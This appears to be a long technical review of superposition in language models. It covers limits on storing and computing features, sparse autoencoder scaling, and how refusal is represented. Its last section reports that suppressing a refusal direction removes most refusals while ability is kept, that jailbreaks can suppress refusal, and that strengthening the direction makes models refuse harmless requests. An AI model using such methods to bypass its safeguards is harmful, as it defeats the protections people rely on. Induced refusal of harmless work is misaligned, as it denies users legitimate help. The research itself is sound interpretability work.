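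The loss in the strong regime also fell roughly as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore used 10,240 features, with one active on average, and widths (m) from 8 to 1,024. They tried three patterns of feature frequency. For a loss proportional to 1/m^α, the predicted α is 1, and they measured 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. When they made the frequencies very unequal, the common features took up more space and overlapped less than average. If language models behave the same way, common linguistic features should receive less interference than a calculation that assumes random directions suggests.

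They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the output layer, which has one vector per token and scores each possible next token by the inner product of its vector with the final activation vector. Every token's vector had clearly nonzero length, and tokens far outnumber dimensions, so Liu, Liu and Gore placed these models in the strong regime. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, though the points were too noisy for them to fit a line.

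For the loss, they ran the models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/m^α + a constant

with the same C and α throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant allows for the part of language that no model can predict. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats tokens as features and examines only the output layer. The paper does not measure the intermediate layers, where a model would detect a harmful request. The exponent is weaker evidence than the overlaps because wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that the loss from processing text across layers may fall at a similar rate.

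The measurements also do little to settle the dispute over step 2. A model family uses nearly the same vocabulary at every size, so the number of token features hardly changes with width. To connect overlap with loss, Liu, Liu and Gore assume that the final activation vector points along the direction of a single token, which amounts to k = 1. Their results support the claim that pairwise overlap falls with width, but they don't show how many features are active at once in the middle of a model, or whether that number rises in larger models.

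Researchers have also observed that the activations of different networks become more alike as the models grow. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) suggests that this is because larger models compress their features less, which distorts the comparison less. This is consistent with k/m falling as models grow, but it does not measure k/m directly.

### What overlap to expect by chance

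Testing for geometric entanglement, or overlap beyond chance, requires a baseline. For one pair of directions chosen in advance, the baseline at width m is 1/√m, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.016 at width 4,096. Suppose a refusal direction and a negation direction have an overlap of 0.05 in models of both widths. About one random pair in four overlaps at least that much in absolute value at width 512, compared with about one in 700 at width 4,096. The overlap therefore suggests a real connection in the larger model but is unremarkable in the smaller one.

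Multiplying each overlap by √m puts the two models on a common scale, giving 1.1 for the small model and 3.2 for the large one. The raw overlap still matters for interference, because chance overlap disturbs a reading as much as any other overlap. A small model can therefore have more interference between refusal and language even if the two are not geometrically entangled.

The overlap expected by chance rises when researchers choose the best match from several candidates. If they extract five independent refusal directions and report the largest positive overlap with negation, chance alone gives about 1.16/√m on average, which is 0.051 at width 512 and 0.018 at width 4,096. If they also count negative overlaps and report the largest in size, chance gives about 1.57/√m. Searching all 100,000 directions of a sparse autoencoder for the closest match to refusal would give the nearest-neighbour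 values above, 0.20 and 0.07, even if every direction were random.

These baselines all assume that directions can point anywhere in the m dimensions. Vompa notes that the activation spaces of language models are not uniform overall. If refusal and language features both lie mostly within the same 100 of a model's 4,096 dimensions, their typical chance overlap is 1/√100 = 0.1, about six times the full-width baseline. A refusal direction could then seem tied to negation even if it overlaps just as much with every other feature in the layer. Researchers can check for this by measuring the refusal direction's overlap with many unrelated features from the same layer, as well as with random vectors.

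## Why computing with features needs more room than storing them

The calculations so far concern storage, meaning whether a layer keeps the value of each feature readable. To refuse a request, a model also has to compute something from those values. A question about cleaning a bathroom asks for instructions, and a question about the history of chemical weapons has a dangerous subject, but neither calls for a refusal. A request for instructions on a dangerous subject usually does. The model therefore needs a new feature, the AND of "asks for instructions" and "the subject is dangerous", which is active only when both of those features are.

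### From reading two features to combining them

Let x₁ be 1 if the user asks for instructions and x₂ be 1 if the subject is dangerous, and let both be 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant equals their AND. For any such sum, the value with both features active equals the two values with one feature active, added together, minus the value with neither. The AND is 0 in those three cases, so the sum would also have to be 0 in the fourth. A single neuron with a ReLU solves the problem:

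ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The expression in brackets is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Interference makes this harder. If a harmless request for instructions produces a reading of 0.3 for "the subject is dangerous", the neuron outputs 0.3 instead of 0 and passes the error to the next layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that the AND can even be impossible to compute. They give a case in which, for each of two features, a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it, but no further layer of neurons can make their AND separable in the same way. The gap at such a boundary can be too small for the next layer to use. They therefore require every reading to be within a fixed error of the true value on every input.

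If each AND of two features has its own neuron, a layer can compute only as many ANDs as it has neurons. But 100,000 features form about five billion pairs. A model doesn't need the AND of most pairs, but it can compute more of the ANDs it does need if several of them share neurons.

### A limit on computing

For a fixed number of active features and a fixed tolerance, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. If N features fit at width 512, about N⁸ fit at width 4,096. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg and colleagues (2026) find that growth is exponential even if the next layer has to read the features linearly.

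Computing has a much lower limit, which Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive by counting. In their task, a network receives a set of on/off features and has to output the ANDs of n listed pairs, in the order of the list. A single network design must be able to do this for any list, with only its weights changing. Three pairs can appear in six orders, so the weights need at least six different settings, which takes three bits. For n pairs there are n! orders, and the number of bits grows as n log n. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has room for a number of bits proportional to m². The number of outputs is therefore at most proportional to

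m² / log m

When the width m grows from 512 to 4,096, m² grows 64-fold and log m grows by a third, so m²/log m grows 48-fold. This illustrates a rate of growth, not a count of features. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the number of layers and the precision of the weights, and a trained network may stay far below the limit.

An example shows how much more width computing can need than storage. Suppose two features are active at a time. By Vompa's formula from the previous section, with an error of at most 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, a width of about 310 is enough to store a million features, and about 380 is enough for a hundred million. Now suppose a network with a single m × m matrix and 8 bits per weight must be able to output ANDs in any order. By the counting argument, it needs a width of at least 1,500 for a million ANDs and about 17,700 for a hundred million.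 Increasing the number of features or ANDs a hundredfold thus adds about a quarter to the width for storage, but multiplies the minimum width for computing by almost 12.

Adler and Shavit prove that the limit still holds, up to a constant, even if the network may be wrong on any fixed share below half of a chosen set of test inputs, with one input for each pair. They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with a width proportional to √n log n, and makes no errors when at most two features are active. For k active features, their extension multiplies the width by a factor that grows as k·2ᵏ. At 50 active features, k·2ᵏ exceeds 10¹⁶, so this construction can't be used to estimate the size of a practical network.

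The order of the outputs arguably need not be counted, since the next layer could adapt to any order. Even without counting it, Adler and Shavit find that the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to n, provided that the list contains at most half of all possible pairs and the network makes few enough errors. The limit on n is then proportional to m², which grows 64-fold between the two widths.

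The bound applies to the range of functions a network design can be trained to compute. It doesn't limit how compactly a network can compute any single function, and a trained language model computes only one. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound could be extended to language models if training the same design on differently shuffled copies of a text gave sufficiently different models, because the weights would then need enough bits to distinguish the shuffles. They don't prove this.

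*The Ball and the Box* (2026) concludes that computing an AND directly takes no more capacity than recovering its inputs, in layers whose width is much larger than k log k, where k is the number of active features. Capacity there means the number of input features that a layer can handle, whereas Adler and Shavit count the different lists of ANDs that the weights can specify. A layer can therefore hold two features well enough to combine them and still have too few weights to specify all the other combinations that the model needs.

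### How ANDs share neurons

Hänni and colleagues describe a layer that computes the AND of every pair of its input features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up those that are active, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two of its features are. The next layer reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both features.

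Suppose 1,000 features feed 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both "asks for instructions" and "the subject is dangerous". If only these two features are active, each of those 100 neurons outputs 1, so their average is 1. If only "asks for instructions" is active, the average is 0. The same 10,000 neurons can be used in this way for all of the roughly 500,000 pairs of features.

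Errors come from other active features. Suppose the user asks for instructions on cleaning a bathroom, which also activates a feature for household products. About 10 of the 100 neurons also read that feature, and each of them outputs 1, so the average rises to 0.1 although the subject isn't dangerous. Each further active feature adds another 0.1 on average, so with ten of them the false reading reaches 1, the same as for a true AND with nothing else active. Errors in this construction always raise the reading, so if the inputs are accurate, the network can wrongly classify a harmless request as dangerous but not a dangerous one as harmless.

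Connecting each neuron to fewer features reduces these errors, but it also leaves fewer neurons connected to both features of a pair. If the probability of a connection falls to 0.01, ten other active features add only 0.1 to the reading, but on average only one of the 10,000 neurons connects to both features, and more than a third of the pairs have no such neuron. Restoring 100 neurons per pair would take a million neurons. In this example, the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of active features to keep the average error constant, whereas for storage the width had to grow only in proportion to that number.

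This layer computes all pairs, possibly with fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's formula seems to allow. The two results are compatible because the all-pairs task is one fixed function, so no weights have to record which pairs to compute or in what order, and random connections suffice. In addition, the guarantee is for very large numbers of features. Shi and colleagues note that the required width contains the eighth power of a logarithm, a term that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. When the input features are themselves in superposition, the width has to grow roughly as the square root of their number.

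Adler and Shavit's network gives each AND its own random set of neurons when the input features each feed only a few ANDs. Both of an AND's inputs add 1 to every neuron in its set, and the network then subtracts 1, so a neuron stays active only if both inputs are present or if another AND's inputs reach the same neuron. For features that feed many ANDs, as "asks for instructions" might, the network uses a shared code for each input, which is closer to the method of Hänni and colleagues. It needs both methods because features that feed few ANDs would interfere too much under the shared code, while those that feed many would overload the separate sets.

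Errors also accumulate when one layer computes with the outputs of another. To correct them, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width m with these corrections can compute about m^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithms and holding the number of active features fixed. Increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 would then multiply the number of features by about 23. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the approach from ANDs to whole small networks packed into a large one, and find that the number that fit depends on the small networks' total number of weights, not neurons. Their first calculation underestimated how errors build up over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes the construction to fix this.

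### Whether trained networks do this

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, described earlier, learned to share neurons in a small example. Later experiments on a larger task gave conflicting results.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute a ReLU for each of 100 rarely active features with values between −1 and 1. The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and its squared value then averages 1/3, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this baseline, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons.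 Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's method might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. The network carried its 100 features in random directions of a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Because these directions overlap slightly, each feature's target effectively contained a small mixture of the other features in addition to the ReLU. When they removed the mixture, the network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture also fell back to the baseline after further training without it. The loss improved as they strengthened the mixture, up to a point, and the neurons mostly aligned with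 the mixture's 50 strongest directions. They could not fully explain how the network used the mixture. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixture and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, their network again learned only 50 of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly a group correcting its own earlier work.

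The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. With squared error, the totals are 1 and 1.28, so dropping a feature is better. With the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same kind of solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

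In the shared solution, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To test whether the combination identifies the feature, researchers placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. The second feature had the strongest output in every pair they tested. Solutions without sharing had 26 to 28 times the loss. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, though only for a single layer with about two active features per input. The outputs also reach only about 81% of their proper strength, according to Shi and colleagues.

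Language models train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, and these experiments don't show whether it leads to sharing or to dropped functions. Evidence from language models themselves is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to the activations barely affected the output. One would expect this if later layers corrected small errors, but they call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

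Finding a readable AND in a model's activations would not show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. A researcher could therefore find a readout for "dangerous request for instructions" in a model that never uses it to decide whether to refuse.

### Neurons and weights against residual-stream dimensions

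The argument from limited capacity is therefore stronger for neurons and weights than for the dimensions of the residual stream. A narrow residual stream can store many more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. With k active features and m dimensions, the typical interference is √(k/m). Computing those features requires weights, and the number of weights in a layer falls with the square of the width. A small model might have room for a direction that represents requests for dangerous instructions, but too few weights to compute it accurately alongside its other features.

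Adler and Shavit also interpret their bound as a limit on how far developers can compress a model without losing functions. Shi and colleagues caution that this holds only if the model's actual task meets the assumptions of the proof. The bound covers a family of tasks that might require any list of ANDs, and the functions that a language model learns may have regularities that let it compute them with fewer weights. A network with too few weights can also leave out functions instead of sharing neurons between them, as the networks trained on squared error did. Like a dropped feature, a missing function would weaken a model's refusals without tying them to grammar.

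The bounds also don't determine which functions share neurons. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a typical feature uses 5.5 neurons, each of which serves about ten other features, so it shares neurons with up to 54 of the other 99. Which features it shares them with hardly matters. A simplified version of the network performed about as well with artificial combinations of neurons that had little overlap as with the learned ones. But all 100 features in this network are equally common and equally important, so a feature can share neurons with any other equally well.

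Some features in a language model are active far more often than others. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, false readings come from other active features, so training can reduce these errors by keeping common language features away from the neurons that compute refusal. Similarly, features in the toy models of storage tended to share space with features that were rarely active.

That preference has less effect if each computation uses most of the neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits of this kind in networks trained to compute ANDs with few neurons but many weights. If language models compute refusal this way, refusal will share neurons with grammar in wide models as well as narrow ones.

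## Whether larger models fill their extra width with more features

A wider model has more room to store features and compute with them. On the opposing view, it fills that room with additional features and ends up just as crowded as a narrow one. Studies of sparse autoencoders seem to support this view, because larger autoencoders keep finding more features. But most of these studies enlarge only the autoencoder and leave the model unchanged.

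### The case for equally crowded models

A larger model can represent more of the rare names, facts and phrasings in text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call this the quantization model of scaling. Features have a natural order, set by how much each reduces the loss, and a larger model learns more of them in that order. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, too, the number of features that narrow networks represent grows faster than their width.

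Interference is typically √(k/m), where k is the number of features active at once and m is the width. It therefore falls as models get wider unless k grows as fast as m, which could happen if, for instance, larger models draw finer distinctions in common text.

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) treats it as established that superposition becomes more pronounced as models grow, and states that Pythia-70M, the smallest of its three models, has the least. It takes this from earlier work on scaling laws, apparently *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. But that study found that the overlap between token directions decreases as width increases.

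### How one feature becomes several

Anthropic's 2023 study *Towards Monosemanticity* gives a well-known example of feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. It described the same layer of 512 neurons using sets of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 learned directions, called dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

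Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode into readable text. The split between the first two reflects a real difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit seldom follows a token made of digits, and the digit feature predicted digits much less strongly than the letter feature did.

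Finer features don't always form a simple tree, because features at one level can both split and merge to form those at the next. The researchers suggest that the model has tight clusters of similar features and a small dictionary represents a whole cluster with one direction. If so, a small dictionary roughly summarizes a large one, and the "correct" number of features matters less than it might seem.

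Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the residual stream halfway through the model. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other features were new, such as a group of earthquake features that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest.

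Even the largest dictionary seemed incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that the model probably contains many more features than the autoencoders found. It also points out that a model can represent a concept without a dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

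### A larger dictionary is not a larger model

The model stays the same in all of these comparisons. The 512 neurons in Anthropic's small model had the same activations whether the researchers described them with 512 directions or with 16,384. Feature splitting shows how finely a dictionary can describe one model, but not how the model would use another thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues also note that enlarging a dictionary changes neither the width of the layer nor the unknown number of features in it. The missing boroughs suggest that Claude 3 Sonnet has more features than the dictionary, but a model half as wide might have those extra features too.

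Splitting a feature also doesn't necessarily increase the number of features active at once. Suppose eleven features replace the San Francisco feature, each covering a separate topic, so that exactly one is active wherever the original was. The dictionary has gained ten features, but the average number active per token is the same. That average rises only if several of the new features are active together, for instance if a token in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge activates separate features for bridges, tourism and the bay.

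In all three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although the number of features in use rose from about 1 million in the smallest dictionary to about 12 million in the largest. The other 22 million features in the largest dictionary were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. An autoencoder can therefore use 12 times as many features without activating 12 times as many at once. The penalty on activity during training keeps the average low, so the average doesn't measure how many features the model itself activates.

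The new features also lie close to the one they replace, so they overlap with one another much more than with unrelated features. If a larger model had eleven nearly parallel features for chemistry instead of one, and only one was active at a time, the interference on a negation reading would hardly change.

### Why more directions need not mean more features

An autoencoder can also find extra directions that don't correspond to extra features in the model. One cause is absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied with features for the first letter of a word. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for words that begin with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but training rewards using few directions, so the "lion" direction can come to encode the first letter too. The L direction then stays inactive on that word and represents "begins with L, except lion".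 Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found a related pattern in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It tested how reliably features activate on new text similar to text that already activates them. Features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average, scoring 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000.

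The same activations can also have more than one exact description. Suppose a model has two independent on/off features, A and B, each active on 10% of tokens. A dictionary with one direction for each feature has an average of 0.20 active directions per token. A dictionary with three directions, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", averages 0.19 and reconstructs the activations just as well. An autoencoder that minimises the number of active directions would therefore learn the three-direction dictionary, even though the model has two features.

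Dictionaries can differ even between nearly identical models. Researchers at Anthropic compared two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. They matched each feature in one model's dictionary to the feature in the other's with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons, so many features have a recognisable counterpart, but the match is far from exact. The researchers could not tell whether the poor matches came from different features in the models or from different ways of splitting the same features.

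Some properties don't fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe a model that tracks the number of characters in a line, using activations that follow a curve as the count rises. An autoencoder can approximate this curve only with several straight directions, and a larger dictionary can use more of them, although the model tracks a single quantity. They also cite an autoencoder that used 593 directions to represent one direction of the activations, which had almost no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. Another autoencoder, trained to preserve the model's output, used two directions for it.

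Features in large dictionaries can still be meaningful. The base64 features matched real differences in prediction, and some of the new features in Claude 3 Sonnet may well be ones that the smaller dictionaries missed. But the size of the dictionary isn't a reliable measure of how many features the model has.

### Measurements on models of different sizes

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes (simple classifiers that try to detect a property of the text from a model's neurons). They limited how many neurons each probe could use to test how widely each feature was spread across a model's neurons. They covered more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

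On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models used the fewest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models split such features. Where a small model has one neuron for text in capitals, a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

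Larger models therefore seem to use extra neurons partly to give existing features more room and partly to add finer ones. Only the second use supports the opposing view. The result for parts of speech is little evidence that small models have to represent grammar in a more tangled form. However, probes measure how a feature lines up with neurons, and a feature can involve many neurons without overlapping any other feature.

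The same study found signs that many features share neurons in the early layers of every model. In one of these layers, three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but their combined activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word pairs tested. Larger models evidently still use superposition, although this evidence doesn't show whether they use it more or less than small ones.

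Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so its recognition of French may be spread across many more of them.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a series of increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's design and training setup, ending with GPT-4 itself. Each autoencoder could use 32 directions per token. Larger models required larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

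The opposing view predicts this, but the larger models may have had more features active at once without having more in total, so that 32 directions left more of each activation unexplained. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 shows how much the limit on active directions matters. With a million directions in the dictionary and 32 active, it gives an error of 0.36, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. A dictionary 16 times as large reduces the error to 0.30, while raising the number active from 32 to 128 in the original dictionary reduces it to 0.28.

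Extra width can also make activations harder to reconstruct if they contain unstructured noise. Among 100,000 random directions, the one closest to a given random vector accounts for about 4% of the vector's squared length at width 512 and 0.5% at width 4,096. A larger model might therefore need a larger dictionary even if it had no more features. Gao and colleagues also note that a low reconstruction error would not prove that a dictionary has found real features. A large enough dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single direction by covering the whole space.

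Among more recent studies, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of features across model sizes. For each token, its autoencoder uses the layer that matters most for the model's prediction, chosen from roughly the middle half of the layers. Zeng and colleagues trained it on two Qwen and two Llama models, always with a dictionary eight times the model's width.

| Model | Width | Directions active per token | Interpretable features | Interpretable features per dimension | Reconstruction error | Overlap between directions |
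|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 32 | 433 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 128 | 13,229 | 3.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 64 | 5,319 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128 | 14,022 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more separable features. The number per dimension also rises with size in both families, which is more than the opposing view requires. But the count depends heavily on the method. Ordinary autoencoders trained on single layers of the same Llama-3.2-1B model gave between 2,675 and 3,135 interpretable features, a little over half as many. Part of the increase may also come from depth, because the larger models had more layers. The autoencoder could select from 17 layers in the larger Llama model and 9 in the smaller one.

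The number of interpretable features also grew at different rates in the two families. In the Llama models, twice the width came with 2.6 times as many features, while in the Qwen models four times the width came with 31 times as many. Most of the Qwen increase comes from the very low count for the smallest model, even though that model's autoencoder used 99.9% of its dictionary.

Interpretability scores are also a weak test of whether a direction is a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions stayed at random values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The feature count in *ScopeSAE* varied by only about 1% over three training runs on Llama-3.2-1B, but this consistency does not show that the count is correct.

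The overlap between learned directions falls with width (last column of the table). The values are close to 1/√m, the typical overlap of random directions, which falls from 0.033 to 0.016 across these widths. This is tentative evidence that the earlier finding about token vectors extends to the middle layers, because random directions would give the same result.

Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers a wider range of sizes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses it on five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 directions at every size, with preset low, medium and high targets for the number active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its main comparison uses 16,384 directions, with 10 to 20 active per token, at every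 size, and it varies these settings only on the largest model. Equal settings help researchers check whether a finding holds across sizes, but neither the dictionary size nor the number of active directions then shows how many features a larger model has. Researchers could still use the collection to repeat Gao and colleagues' comparison of reconstruction errors on open models.

### How many features are active at once

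Nobody appears to have measured well how k changes with model size. Researchers choose the number of active directions in an autoencoder themselves, either directly or through the penalty on activity. Gao and colleagues used 32 for every model, which in effect assumes that k stays constant. Zeng and colleagues increased the number in proportion to width, so that it would remain a similar fraction of each model's capacity. This assumes that k grows in proportion to width, which is what proponents of the opposing view have to show.

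The right number of active directions is hard to find even for a single model. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with too few active directions tend to mix correlated features, while those with too many can mix features in other ways. On artificial data, where researchers know the true features, two measures of how well an autoencoder recovers them gave different optimal numbers. Absorption also distorts the count. For example, the word "lion" may activate only one direction where the model represents two features.

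The reconstruction errors in the table hint that larger models activate more features at once, perhaps even more than in proportion to their width. Within each family, the autoencoder's dictionary and number of active directions grow exactly in proportion to width. If the number of features active at once (k) stayed constant, the larger models should be easier to reconstruct, because their autoencoders could use more directions for the same number of features. Instead, the error rose by about a quarter in both families.

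There are other explanations. All four autoencoders trained on about 100 million tokens, but at the rates Gao and colleagues measured, a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens to converge. The larger dictionaries also had to describe activations from more layers. Two pairs of models are too few to show which explanation is right.

Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet points the other way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a dictionary was likely to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. Going from 1 million to 12 million features in use therefore mainly adds concepts that appear between once in a million and once in 12 million tokens. If the nth most common feature is active on one token in n, the 11 million extra features raise the average number active per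 token by only about 2.5.

If a larger model used its extra width for similarly rare concepts, k would hardly rise. But the threshold comes from a single model and from the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, so it is weak evidence about finer distinctions in common text.

A count that gives less weight to rare features is more useful for measuring interference than a simple total. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calculates one for Pythia-70M using entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the features. In one layer, 21,000 autoencoder features became active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. That number still counts features used across many inputs, whereas k is the number active on a single input.

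k may also grow at a rate between the two assumptions. If k rises by half when the width doubles, typical interference falls by 13%, compared with 29% if k stays constant. The larger model would still be less crowded, but the difference might be too small to notice in its behaviour.

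## How safety behaviour is represented alongside general language ability

Researchers have looked directly inside open chat models to see whether the features behind refusal overlap with those behind ordinary language, which counting features can't show. Two papers from 2024 gave simple accounts of refusal, one as a single direction in the activations and the other as a small share of the weights. Both suggested that refusal can be separated from general ability, but later work has complicated both accounts.

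### Refusal as one direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they used the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate refusal direction. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when this direction was suppressed, and refused even harmless requests when it was strengthened. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

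General ability hardly changed when Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (maths word problems) moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They note that TruthfulQA's questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies come close to topics that models refuse, so this fall may partly reflect the change in refusal itself.

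These results show that a model can lose most of its refusals and keep its general ability, which is good evidence that general ability does not depend strongly on refusal. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction is separate from language features, because deleting a direction removes little of any feature that only partly overlaps it. A language feature with an overlap of 0.3 would lose only 9% of its squared length, which a benchmark might not detect. Arditi and colleagues also chose among candidate directions partly by how little each one changed the model's other behaviour, so their method favours directions with few side effects. They did not test whether damaging language ability changes refusals.

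Wollschläger and colleagues found that more than one direction can control refusal. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions where any mixture with no negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone, and every model they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions. Five dimensions are about 0.1% of a layer of width 4,096 and 1% of a layer of width 512, so these cones use only a small share of a layer's dimensions even in a narrow model.

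Recognising harm and deciding to refuse can also involve different directions. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Suppressing a refusal direction may therefore leave the recognition of harm intact. Recognising harm depends more on understanding the sentence than refusing does, so a small side effect from removing refusal is weak evidence of how closely recognition is tied to language.

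Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reasons for refusing included hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had inner products of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of these directions made all three models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusals at about the same level. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

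An inner product of 0.5 between two refusal directions is about 30 times the typical chance overlap at width 4,096, but part of it may come from how Joad and colleagues calculated the directions. For most kinds of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the same harmless prompts from the refusal average. If two refusal averages and the harmless average were unrelated and equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless average would then meet at 60 degrees, giving an inner product of exactly 0.5. The overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the refusals share a mechanism.

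The paper's sparse autoencoder analysis is better evidence of a shared core. A small set of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, alongside features specific to a topic or style. Combining the features for each kind of refusal closely reproduced that kind's direction, with average inner products of 0.85 to 0.97. These results show how the kinds of refusal relate to one another, but not how far the shared core overlaps with features for syntax or negation.

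### Safety as a small share of the weights

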